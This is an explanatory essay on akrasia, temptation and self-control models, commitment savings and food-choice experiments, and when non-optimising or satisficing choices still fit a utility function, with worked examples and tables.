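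A person who acts against her judgement may even choose better than if she had followed it. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but discounts these feelings whenever she reconsiders and concludes that she should carry on. She is not suited to chemistry, however, and has very good reasons to leave. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally, without knowing it, when she quits on impulse. Defenders of the traditional view reply that she still reasons badly, since she ignores her own conclusion.

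Emily's desire to leave is not an optimising desire, whoever is right about her rationality. It may respond to what really is good for her, but it grows while her *belief* about what is best stays the same. Even Penner, who thinks that everyone wants what really is best, would have to explain why Emily's desire led her to act against that belief.

### Does the judgement itself change?

A defender of the optimising assumption can agree about what Hannah does and still deny that she acts against her judgement, because she may have changed her mind. At eleven she thought going to bed would be best, at midnight the episode seemed worth the lost sleep, and in the morning she thinks she was a fool. Philosophers call this judgement shift. Socrates uses it to explain the dinner guest who underestimates tomorrow's pain, and Carone uses it to explain Leontius.

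There are at least four explanations of what happened at midnight:

| Explanation | What she thinks best as she watches | Could she stop? | Does it refute the optimising assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict akrasia | Going to bed | Yes | Yes |
| Judgement shift | Watching | Yes | No |
| She has stopped thinking about which is best | Neither | Yes | Yes, because her desire follows no judgement |
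| Compulsion | Going to bed | No | No, if she is not acting intentionally |

In all four cases, she plans to go to bed, stays up and regrets it, so we cannot tell from her plan and regret which explanation is right.

Economists often model changes of mind like this as *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, illustrate it with two goods whose benefits arrive in two periods. Suppose that a piece of fruit yields 25 units of utility when a person eats it and 200 in the next period, because it is good for her, while a chocolate bar yields 100 in each. She counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. If she is choosing what to eat now, the totals are:

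- Fruit: 25 + (0.5 × 200) = 125
- Chocolate: 100 + (0.5 × 100) = 150

If she is choosing for a later period, neither benefit is immediate, so she halves both:

- Fruit: 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5
- Chocolate: 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100

She therefore plans to eat the fruit but then eats the chocolate, although she knows the benefits of both throughout. If these totals represent how good she judges each option to be, she always does what she judges best. But they might represent only how strongly each option attracts her, in which case she could think the fruit was better even as she eats the chocolate.

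Read and van Leeuwen looked for this reversal among 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered in a week, and asked which one they would want. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts, Mars bars and Snickers. When they returned, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice. Some people made their first choice just after lunch, and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The second choice also came at one of these two times, which made four groups of 50.

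Ninety-nine people chose fruit in advance, but about 70 of them took an unhealthy snack when the time came. Of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit.

Unexpected hunger cannot explain all of these changes. In the group that made both choices after lunch, 37 of the 50 people chose fruit in advance, and 62 per cent of those 37 then switched. They first chose in the same state, so they knew how they would feel when they chose again. They were willing to demand self-control of themselves a week ahead but not on the day, and Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to give up after one last cigarette.

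Hunger also affected the advance choices. Among people due to receive their snack after lunch, 26 per cent of those who had just eaten when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 44 per cent of those who were hungry. Hunger more likely changed people's view of what they would want than merely overpowered their judgement. An overpowering craving might make them grab a chocolate bar now, but it would be odd for it to make them order one for a time when they expected to be full. This is evidence that appetite can distort people's forecasts of what they will want, and judgements about the best option depend on such forecasts.

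Nobody asked the people who switched a week later whether they had changed their minds about what was best, so the study does not show that they had. Other people had ranked the fruit as healthier, but someone can think one snack is healthier and still reasonably choose another because it tastes much better. A participant who took a Snickers may have judged it the best snack, or judged the apple better and given in, or not considered the question. She may also have broken a resolution. Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is abandoning a resolution too easily, whether or not one still thinks it was right.

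### A model of temptation

People can also fight a temptation without changing their minds. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model a person who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she isn't hungry and thinks the healthy dish is better. She knows the unhealthy one will tempt her at lunchtime, so she may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve it.

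The model gives each dish two numbers. Its considered value, *u*, is what the dish is worth to her when there is nothing else to choose. Its temptation value, *v*, measures how strongly it attracts her at lunchtime. The value of a menu is:

*U*(menu) = the highest *u* + *v* on the menu − the highest *v* on the menu

At lunchtime, she eats the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. If it is also the most tempting dish, the two *v* terms cancel out and the menu is worth the *u* of that dish. If it isn't, she has to resist the most tempting dish, which lowers the menu's value by the difference between the two dishes' temptation values.

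Suppose that salad has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 0. Cake has a *u* of 1, and its *v* is at first 2 and then 5:

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value of the menu | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 4 | 0 | 4 | Salad |
| Cake only (*v* = 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cake |
| Both (cake's *v* = 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | Salad |
| Cake only (*v* = 5) | 6 | 5 | 1 | Cake |
| Both (cake's *v* = 5) | 6 | 5 | 1 | Cake |

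When the cake's temptation value is 2, she eats salad whether or not cake is available. But a menu with both is worth only 2 to her, compared with 4 for salad alone, because resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 2. When the temptation value is 5, resisting would lower the menu's value by 5, but salad is worth only 3 more than cake, so she eats the cake. Having both dishes on the menu is then no better than having cake alone. Her choice changes at a temptation value of 3, where the two dishes have the same *u* + *v*.

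An ordinary maximiser would never prefer a menu to the same menu with extra dishes, because she could always ignore the extras. Gul and Pesendorfer allow extra dishes to make a menu worse, but only within a limit they call *set betweenness*. If someone likes one menu at least as much as another, the menu that combines them must be no better than the first and no worse than the second. They prove that a person's ranking of menus fits their formula if and only if it meets this condition and three more familiar ones: the ranking is complete and consistent, has no sudden jumps, and treats lotteries as expected utility theory does.

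These conditions leave out some familiar kinds of temptation. Only the most tempting dish matters in the formula, so a trolley with six equally tempting cakes is no harder to resist than one cake. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations may add up. Their model also makes each further unit of resistance as hard as the last. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, let each unit be harder than the last. Their version keeps set betweenness but drops the condition about lotteries.

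### What does the tempted person maximise?

The person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model always maximises a utility function. In the morning she picks the menu with the highest *U*, and at lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest *u* + *v*, which is not always the available dish with the highest *u*. If *u* represents her judgement of what is best, then she acts against that judgement when she eats the very tempting cake.

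We can also interpret the same numbers differently. With the very tempting cake in front of her, eating the salad is worth 4 − 5 = −1 after we subtract 5 for the effort of resisting, while eating the cake is worth 1. Gul and Pesendorfer describe her choice as the best compromise between the value of the dish and the cost of self-control. If she sees it that way too, she believes that giving in is the best she can do in the circumstances, and her desire for the cake may be optimising.

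The formula is the same on both interpretations, so to decide between them we would have to know what she thinks as she picks up her fork. She might think that resisting the cake would spoil her lunch and isn't worth it. Or she might eat the cake while thinking that she should have the salad, despite the discomfort of resisting. In that second case, the "cost" of 5 measures only how strongly the cake tempts her, not a drawback that she has judged decisive.

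Gul and Pesendorfer also consider a limiting case in which resisting is so hard that she always takes the most tempting dish, and *u* only decides between equally tempting ones. They point out that she then behaves exactly like a person in an older model by Robert Strotz (1955), whose preferences change between morning and lunchtime. Both would book a table at the salad restaurant, but would order the cake if it were available. So we couldn't tell from even a complete record of the restaurants and dishes she chooses whether she gave in to temptation or changed her mind.

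The two models do differ on whether she would be better off with no cake on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer say that she would. On Strotz's model, her morning self would be better off, but her lunchtime self would be worse off because she would lose the dish she prefers.

### Locking money away

People often restrict their own options. John's *When Commitment Fails* gives the examples of going shopping with a fixed amount of cash and no credit card, and keeping no chocolate in the house. An ordinary maximiser would have no reason to do this unless the restriction brought some other benefit.

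Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested whether people would accept a restriction on their savings. The title refers to the episode in the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, the researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new account. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for emergencies, such as illness or a death in the family, or if the client moved away.

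Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account, and 167 of them also bought a locked box to which only the bank had the key. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer, including people who turned the account down, than in the control group. This difference was 81 per cent of what clients had saved before the trial.

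Before making the offer, the researchers had also asked clients to choose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. Women who were more impatient when the earlier sum was available immediately than when both sums were in the future were more likely to open an account. The association for men was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that some people expect to spend money they would rather save, and will give up access to it for that reason. We can learn from it what a client preferred on the day she opened the account, but not what she would have thought later if she could have withdrawn the money and spent it on a party. Ashraf and colleagues say that their results fit both the temptation model and models in which preferences change over time.

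Some clients may have had a different reason. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of further results by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. A woman in this position might lock her money away to protect it from her husband's decisions rather than her own.

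J-PAL (2021), a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve later trials of 21 savings products with some form of commitment and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

### Do the food experiments replicate?

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, combined the two kinds of experiment. They offered free home deliveries to 389 customers of two grocery shops in poor neighbourhoods, first in Chicago and then, to check the results, in Los Angeles. As in Amsterdam, people did not know they were in an experiment. Each customer had a budget and ordered a week ahead from a list of 20 foods. When the food arrived, the driver unexpectedly let them exchange up to four items.

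Forty-six per cent of customers exchanged at least one food item. On average, the new selections contained less fruit, fewer vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Before later deliveries, customers could choose to give up the option of making exchanges, and 53 per cent did so. But those who had changed their first order were less likely to give it up (44 per cent) than those who had not (60 per cent). Both the reversal and this pattern appeared in both cities.

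Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the worst self-control problems may be the least aware of them. This is possible, but it assumes that customers who exchanged vegetables for something richer had failed to control themselves. A customer who thought on reflection that she had improved her order would have no reason to restrict her next choice. Customers who gave in akratically would have known they were acting against their judgement, so we might expect them to be keener than others on a restriction. The finding therefore fits judgement shift, or an ordinary change of taste, somewhat better than strict akrasia. It is far from decisive, since someone may recognise a lapse and still be confident that it won't happen again. Other studies, including the savings trial, have found that people whose choices are inconsistent are slightly more likely to want a commitment.

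The reversal is also smaller in some settings than in the Amsterdam results. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* describes an experiment at an employee cafeteria in which a delay between ordering lunch and collecting it cut the calories ordered by about 5 per cent, though this result was only marginally statistically significant. In a university study, ordering in advance cut the calories ordered by about 10 per cent.

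Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, found no overall reversal. In three weekly sessions, they asked 73 students at a college canteen in Bavaria to choose lunches from the whole menu, both for the same day and for a week later. Across 3,666 choices, the meals chosen on the day were no less healthy overall than those ordered in advance. Students did switch to less healthy main dishes on the day, but they balanced these with healthier desserts, so an experiment that offered only main dishes would have made them look weak-willed. The office workers in Amsterdam chose only a single snack, so we do not know whether those who took the chocolate ate a lighter dinner.

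With work instead of food, the reversal may depend on whether people are sure of the consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers split 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when workers were certain that their choice would take effect. An immediate and certain escape from work may be more tempting than an uncertain one, or it may seem more worthwhile.

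Even a perfectly reliable reversal would not show which choice, if either, expressed the person's judgement of what was best. Economists usually treat the earlier choice as the true preference and the later one as a mistake, a practice that Sadoff and colleagues describe as "simply tradition". They estimated that the typical inconsistent customer, by exchanging food, lost about 5 per cent of the order's utility as measured by the preferences in her advance order, but gained about as much as measured by her preferences at the door.

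To find out whether she acted against her judgement, the driver would have had to ask her, during the exchange, what she thought best. Hare would warn that if she said "the vegetables" and took something else, she might only be repeating what nutritionists say. But she might also say calmly that she would do better to keep the vegetables, that this is her own opinion and that nothing is forcing her, and then hand them back.

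## When do non-optimising choices still fit a utility function?

An economist can predict a customer's food orders without knowing what the customer thought best when she handed back the vegetables. A utility function is enough if she always chooses the available option it ranks highest. Only some people who fail to choose what they think best have such a function. Whether they do depends on whether their choices from different menus are consistent with one another, where a menu is any set of options someone might have to choose from. Risk complicates the matter, so we will assume for now that people know exactly what each option will bring them.

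### Preferences, menus and two conditions

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she likes one of them at least as much as the other. She may be indifferent between them, but she can always compare them. Her preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C.

When there are finitely many options, anyone whose preferences meet both conditions has a utility function. We can build one by giving each option a score equal to the number of options she likes no more than that one, including the option itself. This is one way to get scores of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water. If her preferences fail either condition, no set of numbers will match them, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

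Nobody can see a preference, so economists often start from choices. A choice function lists the options that a person would be willing to take from each menu. The list contains several options if she would be happy with any of them, but it is never empty. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, stated two conditions that such a function may or may not meet:

- *Alpha*: if she would choose an option from a large menu, she would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. In Sen's illustration, a world champion who comes from Pakistan must also be the champion of Pakistan.
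- *Beta*: if she would choose either of two options from a small menu, then in any larger menu she would choose both or neither. If two Pakistanis share the national title and one of them is a world champion, so is the other.

Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* sets out a theorem that choices meet both alpha and beta if and only if a preference ranking can represent them. On a finite set of options, the two conditions therefore guarantee a utility function.

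The main step is to show that the ranking is transitive. Suppose a woman is willing to take A from a menu of A and B, and B from a menu of B and C. If she is willing to take C from a menu of all three, then by alpha she is also willing to take it from B and C. She is willing to take B from that pair too, so by beta she is willing to take B from all three. By the same reasoning, if she is willing to take B from all three, she is also willing to take A. She is willing to take at least one of the three, so she is willing to take A, and by alpha she is willing to take A from a menu of A and C.

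This reasoning doesn't depend on what she thinks is good, so we can test any non-optimiser's choices against the two conditions.

### A craving of fixed strength

Colin, who craves whisky and sees no good in it, does meet them. Suppose that we can measure both how good he judges each drink to be and how strongly he craves it, and that he takes the available drink with the highest total:

| Drink | Judged value | Strength of craving | Total |
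|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Beer | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Whisky | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Each drink's total stays the same whatever other drinks are available, so the totals are a utility function for Colin, though they don't measure how good he thinks the drinks are. His judgement still has some influence, since he would drink water if he came to value it at 10. But we could not work out the size of that influence from the totals, because other combinations of value and craving could produce the same ones.

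The craving does have to keep the same strength from one menu to the next. Suppose Colin's craving for beer is weaker, so he would choose water over beer, but the smell of chips strengthens it. When the barman adds chips to the menu, Colin takes the beer. He chooses beer from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates alpha.

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe another drinker whose choices can fit a utility function even though they go against his interests. Alcohol is worth 1 to him and being drunk is worth −2, while abstaining and being sober are both worth 0. He chooses as if drinking would not affect whether he was drunk. Whatever state he imagines himself in, alcohol adds 1, so he drinks and ends up with −1 when he could have had 0. Dalton and Ghosal say that he either holds this mistaken belief about drinking or merely acts as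 if he did. A utility function fits his choices in both cases, but in the first he is like the dinner guest in the *Protagoras*, who does what she wrongly thinks best, and in the second he may be closer to Colin.

### Wanting only enough

Sam needs 80 for his painting and doesn't care about getting more. Suppose that several buyers make offers at the same time and that no more will come. He would accept any offer of at least 80, and if there were none, he would take the highest. With *v* for the size of an offer and *t* for the amount he needs, his utility function is:

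*u* = min(*v*, *t*), the smaller of *v* and *t*

For offers of 95, 83, 76 and 60, the function gives 80, 80, 76 and 60. If any offer on the menu is at least 80, the offers Sam would accept are exactly those with the highest utility, 80. If none is, the cap makes no difference and the largest offer has the highest utility. The function therefore fits Sam's choices exactly, even though he may knowingly take 83 when he could have had 95.

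A person who wants only enough can therefore be a perfect utility maximiser, but only if "enough" means the same on every menu. Suppose Sam would settle for 80 when he had two offers but wanted at least 90 when he had three. If the only offers were 95 and 83, he would accept either. If a third buyer then offered 60, he would accept only the 95. This would violate beta, which requires that two offers acceptable on a smaller menu be either both acceptable or both unacceptable when more offers are added. Herbert Simon's satisficers raise their standards when good options are easy to find, and some of them may choose in this way.

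### Settling for nearly the best

Ines gives restaurants marks out of ten. She is happy with any restaurant within 2 marks of the best one available, and tonight she is considering places with marks of 10, 9 and 7.5:

| Restaurants available | Where Ines would eat |
|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | Either |
| 9 and 7.5 | Either |
| 10 and 7.5 | Only the 10 |
| All three | The 10 or the 9 |

If only the 9 and the 7.5 are open, she would go to either. If the 10 is open too, she would still go to the 9 but not the 7.5, which violates beta. Her indifference is not transitive, because she is indifferent between the 10 and the 9, and between the 9 and the 7.5, but prefers the 10 to the 7.5. A utility function would have to give all three restaurants the same number and also give the 10 a higher number than the 7.5.

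We can predict everything Ines would do from her marks and her margin of 2, but we cannot describe her choices by giving each restaurant a single number and saying she always picks the highest. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied preferences like hers in 1956 and called them *semiorders*. They seem natural wherever people cannot detect small differences or do not think them worth bothering about.

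### Settling for better than average

Viktor is looking for a flat and would take any that is at least as good as the average of those on offer. An estate agent shows him three, which he marks 10, 6 and 0. The average is about 5.3, so he would take the 10 or the 6. If the agent withdraws the flat marked 0, the average rises to 8 and he would take only the 10. Alpha fails, because he would choose the 6 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

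The renter would never take the worst flat, but having it among the options makes the flat he rates 6 acceptable to him. A letting agent could therefore get him to accept the 6 by including a worse flat in the tour.

The average of two different marks lies between them, so Viktor takes the better flat whenever he sees only two. A researcher who offered him only pairs would miss this habit and conclude that he always chooses the best.

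Other simple rules have the same effect. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) mentions people who choose the second-best option. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine orders the £20 bottle from a list priced at £15, £20 and £30. If the £15 bottle runs out, she orders the £30 one.

### Options that someone cannot rank

Leila cannot rank a career in music against one in nursing, even if nursing pays slightly more. If her only options were music and nursing at the usual salary, she would be willing to choose either. If nursing at a slightly higher salary were also available, she would still be willing to choose music, but not nursing at the usual salary, because she prefers the better-paid nursing job. Her choices therefore violate beta.

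Her choices follow the same pattern as Ines's, with A in place of the restaurant marked 10, B in place of the 9 and A-minus in place of the 7.5. From these menus alone, we could not tell whether a woman who chose this way thought the differences were too small to matter or was unable to compare the options.

A fourth option could separate them. Suppose Leila can also get a small scholarship to study music, and call that option B-plus. She prefers B-plus to B, just as she prefers A to A-minus, but neither small improvement settles which career to choose. If offered A and B, she would still take either, and the same is true if she is offered B-plus and A-minus.

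Ines could not choose like this, because at least one of the improvements would settle her choice between careers. If she rejected A-minus when A was available, A would have to be more than 2 marks better. Likewise, B-plus would have to be more than 2 marks better than B. If A's mark is at least as high as B-plus's, then A is also more than 2 marks above B, and she would reject B when A was available. If B-plus has the higher mark, then it is more than 2 marks above A-minus, and she would reject A-minus when B-plus was available.

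### Choosing the best and choosing something unbeaten

Sen did not think people like Leila irrational. As Gray explains, Sen held that a person may leave two options unranked because she has not finished comparing them, or because she has concluded that they are not comparable. He distinguished two ways of choosing:

- *Optimising* is choosing an option that is at least as good as every other option on the menu.
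- *Maximising* is choosing an option that no other option on the menu beats.

Leila cannot optimise when choosing between A, A-minus and B. She considers neither A nor B at least as good as the other, so none of the three is best. But she can maximise by choosing A or B, because no option is better than either. Sen illustrated this distinction with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the ass were willing to maximise, it would eat either haystack.

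Confusingly, Leila maximises in Sen's sense but is not what economists call a utility maximiser. Utility maximisers always choose an option that their utility function ranks at least as high as every other, which Sen would call optimising.

Any best option is also unbeaten, but an option can be unbeaten without being best, even when something else on the menu is best. Suppose a man is indifferent between a play and a film, and between the film and a concert, but cannot compare the play with the concert. The film is the only best option because it is at least as good as both of the others, but the play and the concert are also unbeaten because no option is better than either. If a person's preferences are complete, the best options and the unbeaten options are always the same.

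Treating the options Leila cannot rank as equally good would not give her a utility function, although Gray notes that it does turn any maximiser in Sen's sense into an optimiser. Leila would count as indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-minus, but she would still prefer A to A-minus. Her preferences would then be complete but no longer transitive, so she, like Ines, would have no utility function.

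It would also misrepresent what she thinks. In an example of Gray's, someone must choose between saving a life and winning a large sum of money but cannot rank them. Whichever he chooses, an economist watching him would wrongly infer that he preferred it.

### What breaks the model

We can now compare the five people, and also ask whether each of them might knowingly take something worse than another available option:

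| Person | What the person would take | Alpha | Beta | Utility function? | Might knowingly take something worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | The highest total of judged value and craving | Holds | Holds | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Anything worth at least 80, or else the best | Holds | Holds | Yes | Yes |
| Ines | Anything within 2 of the best | Holds | Fails | No | Yes |
| Viktor | Anything at or above the average | Fails | Holds for his three flats | No | Yes |
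| Leila | Anything that nothing else beats | Holds | Fails | No | No |

The utility model fails when the standard for an acceptable option depends on which other options are available, as it does for Ines and Viktor, or when comparisons between options are missing, as they are for Leila. Leila has no utility function even though she never takes anything she thinks worse than an alternative. Indifference to the good does not make the model fail, since Colin pays the least attention to the good and still has a utility function.

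Even someone who always does what he thinks best can violate alpha. In another of Gray's examples, a professor at a party sees two mangos and two apples in a bowl and asks his wife for a mango. Another guest takes the second mango, and the professor quickly asks for an apple instead. He would choose the mango from the fuller bowl but not from the emptier one, although everything he might take from the emptier bowl was in the fuller one too. He presumably thinks it rude to take the last mango, so at each moment he asks for what he then thinks best. (Economists can restore a utility function here by counting "the last mango" as a different option from "one of two mangos".)

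### Do people stop at good enough?

It is hard to tell from ordinary choices whether people are satisficers. Suppose a shopper takes the first item she sees that is good enough. If she always searches the shelves in the same order, her choices fit a utility function that ranks the satisfactory items by the order in which she sees them and the unsatisfactory ones below them by quality. She therefore looks like any other maximiser. If her search order can change each time, *any* record of purchases is consistent with satisficing, because she might have found every item good enough and bought whichever she saw first.

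A person's purchases may not reveal her preferences. Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that someone who takes one option over another may not have noticed the better one. They propose recording how a person's provisional choice changes as she thinks.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, did this with students at New York University. Each option was a sum of money written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so the students had to do arithmetic to find its value. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations per option.

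In the simplest version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time, and their winnings fell short of the maximum by an average of $3.12 per round, or 17 per cent. They missed the best option in about 7 per cent of rounds with 10 options and three operations, and in 65 per cent of rounds with 40 options and seven operations.

In the main version, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. They received whatever they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards, so their best strategy was to always keep the best option found so far selected. For almost 70 per cent of the students, more than nine in ten changes were to an option at least as valuable as the previous one. This is what we would expect of people who work through a menu one item at a time and keep the best they have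 found.

The researchers then estimated how much an option had to be worth for a typical student to stop looking:

| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule of continuing to search below these levels and stopping above them matched about 86 per cent of decisions with the simpler sums and 78 per cent with the harder ones. Choosing at random whether to stop would have matched the rule half the time. Students who found a valuable option early also stopped early, so they did not seem to be searching for a fixed period.

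Caplin and colleagues also worked out how someone should search if each extra calculation takes a fixed amount of effort. Like Priya with her painting, such a person should lower her threshold when searching gets harder, and the students did settle for less when the sums were harder. But their thresholds also rose with the number of options, which does not affect the ideal threshold. In the version with random payment moments, the ideal threshold falls as the round goes on, since later discoveries are less likely to count, but the researchers found no sign of such a fall among the students. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many situations, as Simon had proposed, instead of calculating the ideal search for each one.

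Because their thresholds rise, these students may not fit Sam's capped utility function. With the simpler sums, a typical student would have settled for either $12 or $16 on a menu of 10 options, but only for $16 on a menu of 40. If the larger menu contains the smaller one, this violates beta.

The students may not have shared Sam's desires. They stopped looking before they knew what else was available, and when they did find something better they usually took it. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, 2011) came to a similar conclusion by tracking people's eyes as they chose. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for stopping combined features of ideal search and satisficing. Both experiments are good evidence that people stop searching once they find something good enough, but not that they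 are content with less than the best when they can see it.

### How nearly do people fit a utility function?

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested directly whether people's choices fit any utility function. They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each over the internet. In each round, people divided a budget between a blue and a red account, where points in one could cost more than points in the other. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and the person earned the points in it. People were paid for one round, also picked at random.

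The test checks whether a utility function over divisions of points could explain all 25 choices. It does not assume that people maximise expected utility, even though chance decided the payment.

Suppose Marta has 100 to spend. In the first round, a blue point costs 1 and a red point costs 2, and she buys 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round, the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 blue and 20 red. Each time, the combination she bought in the other round would have cost only 80. If she always wants more points, she must have preferred 20 blue and 40 red in the first round, but 40 blue and 20 red in the second.

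The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles across several choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with the number of points explains them all. He also proposed a score for people who violate the axiom, which is the largest fraction to which we could shrink all their budgets and remove the contradictions. Marta's score is 0.8, because with a budget of less than 80 she could not have afforded the alternative in either round.

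The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average, so their budgets had to shrink by an average of about 12 per cent. Just under 23 per cent had no contradictions, which means their choices fitted a utility function exactly, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for counting someone as close to consistent. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. Most of the participants therefore came much closer to maximising a utility function than chance would explain.

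Younger people and those with higher incomes or more education tended to score higher. Among households with similar income and education, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions.

They add that consistency is not enough for choosing well. Someone who put every point in the blue account would have a perfect score, even if blue points were often more expensive and both accounts were equally likely to pay. Such choices, like Colin's orders at the bar, can fit a utility function perfectly without being sensible. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything in the same account.

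A low score is also hard to interpret, because the test assumes that people always want more. Marta might want at least 20 points in each account and not care about the rest. Both of her purchases would then satisfy her equally, and a capped utility function like Sam's would explain them, but she would still score 0.8. A person who is content with enough can therefore look inconsistent in this experiment even though they have a utility function.

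### Intransitive, incomplete or careless?

*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with three accounts instead of two. With two accounts, any contradictory set of choices must include two that contradict each other, as Marta's do. With three, a person could prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X without any two of her choices contradicting each other. That pattern would suggest that her preferences were complete but not transitive.

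Of 168 students in California who made 50 choices each, only 27 (16 per cent) were perfectly consistent. The other 141 each made at least one contradictory pair of choices. Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories that give up only transitivity cannot explain these choices. Their conclusion does not cover people like Ines, because they too assume that anyone who passes up a cheaper combination prefers the one she bought. Ines might pass up a slightly better combination without preferring the one she bought.

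Contradictory pairs could come from careless clicking or from incomplete preferences, since someone who cannot rank two options may take one today and the other tomorrow. The median student had four contradictory pairs, but shrinking the budgets by about 3 per cent was enough to remove all of that student's contradictions. Discrepancies this small look more like slips, or a lack of interest in small amounts, than an inability to compare the options.

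If consistency were a general ability, people who showed it in one kind of decision would tend to show it in others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares consistency in risky laboratory choices with consistency in supermarket food purchases and finds no correlation. This counts against Choi and colleagues' interpretation of their scores, but not conclusively, because a shopper can contradict her earlier purchases for good reasons, such as having guests or growing tired of rice.

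Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, argue from different evidence that people leave many options unranked. They count someone as preferring an option only if she is still drawn to it when irrelevant details of how the choice is presented change, and many apparent preferences fail this test.

Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to consider two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one of the figures left blank and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 12 per cent of this second group gave answers that implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

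The two questions should have produced the same ranking, so many people probably had no settled view about how much a clean beach was worth. Or they might have had a definite preference each time, but one that depended on how the researchers asked. Leila's case differs from both because she has thought about her two careers and still does not rank them.

Cailloux and Destercke report a proposal by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer to treat two options as unranked if a person would pay a small amount to postpone choosing between them. Ines would pay nothing to delay choosing between restaurants marked 10 and 9, since she would be happy with either. Leila might pay for another month before choosing between nursing and music, but she might also do so because she hoped to learn something that would make one of them better.

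## What happens to "good enough" when outcomes are uncertain?

Sam needed 80 for his painting and knew what each buyer would pay. Suppose instead that one buyer offers 75 in cash, while another promises 100 but may never send the money. Sam still wants only enough, but we can no longer predict from this which offer he would take. He might take the 75 because it would pay off most of his debt, or gamble on the 100 because only that would pay off all of it. When outcomes are uncertain, "good enough" can mean several things, and not all of them fit the standard model of choice.

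### What risk adds to the utility model

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the main theorem about choice under risk in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). They considered someone choosing between gambles, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with the chance of each. A sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome. They showed that a person's preferences meet four conditions if and only if some utility function over outcomes has a higher expected value for whichever gamble she prefers. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles. Risk adds two more:

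- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: she likes A at least as much as B if and only if she likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A.

The idea behind independence is that C should make no difference. Suppose someone will get C if a coin lands heads, whatever she chooses. Her choice matters only if the coin lands tails, so she should choose as if she were deciding between A and B.

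The thirsty walker's preferences illustrate how these conditions produce a utility function. She prefers cold spring water to warm tap water, and tap water to none. By continuity, some chance of spring water, with no water otherwise, is exactly as good to her as tap water for certain. If that chance is 60 per cent, and we give spring water a utility of 10 and no water 0, tap water must have a utility of 6.

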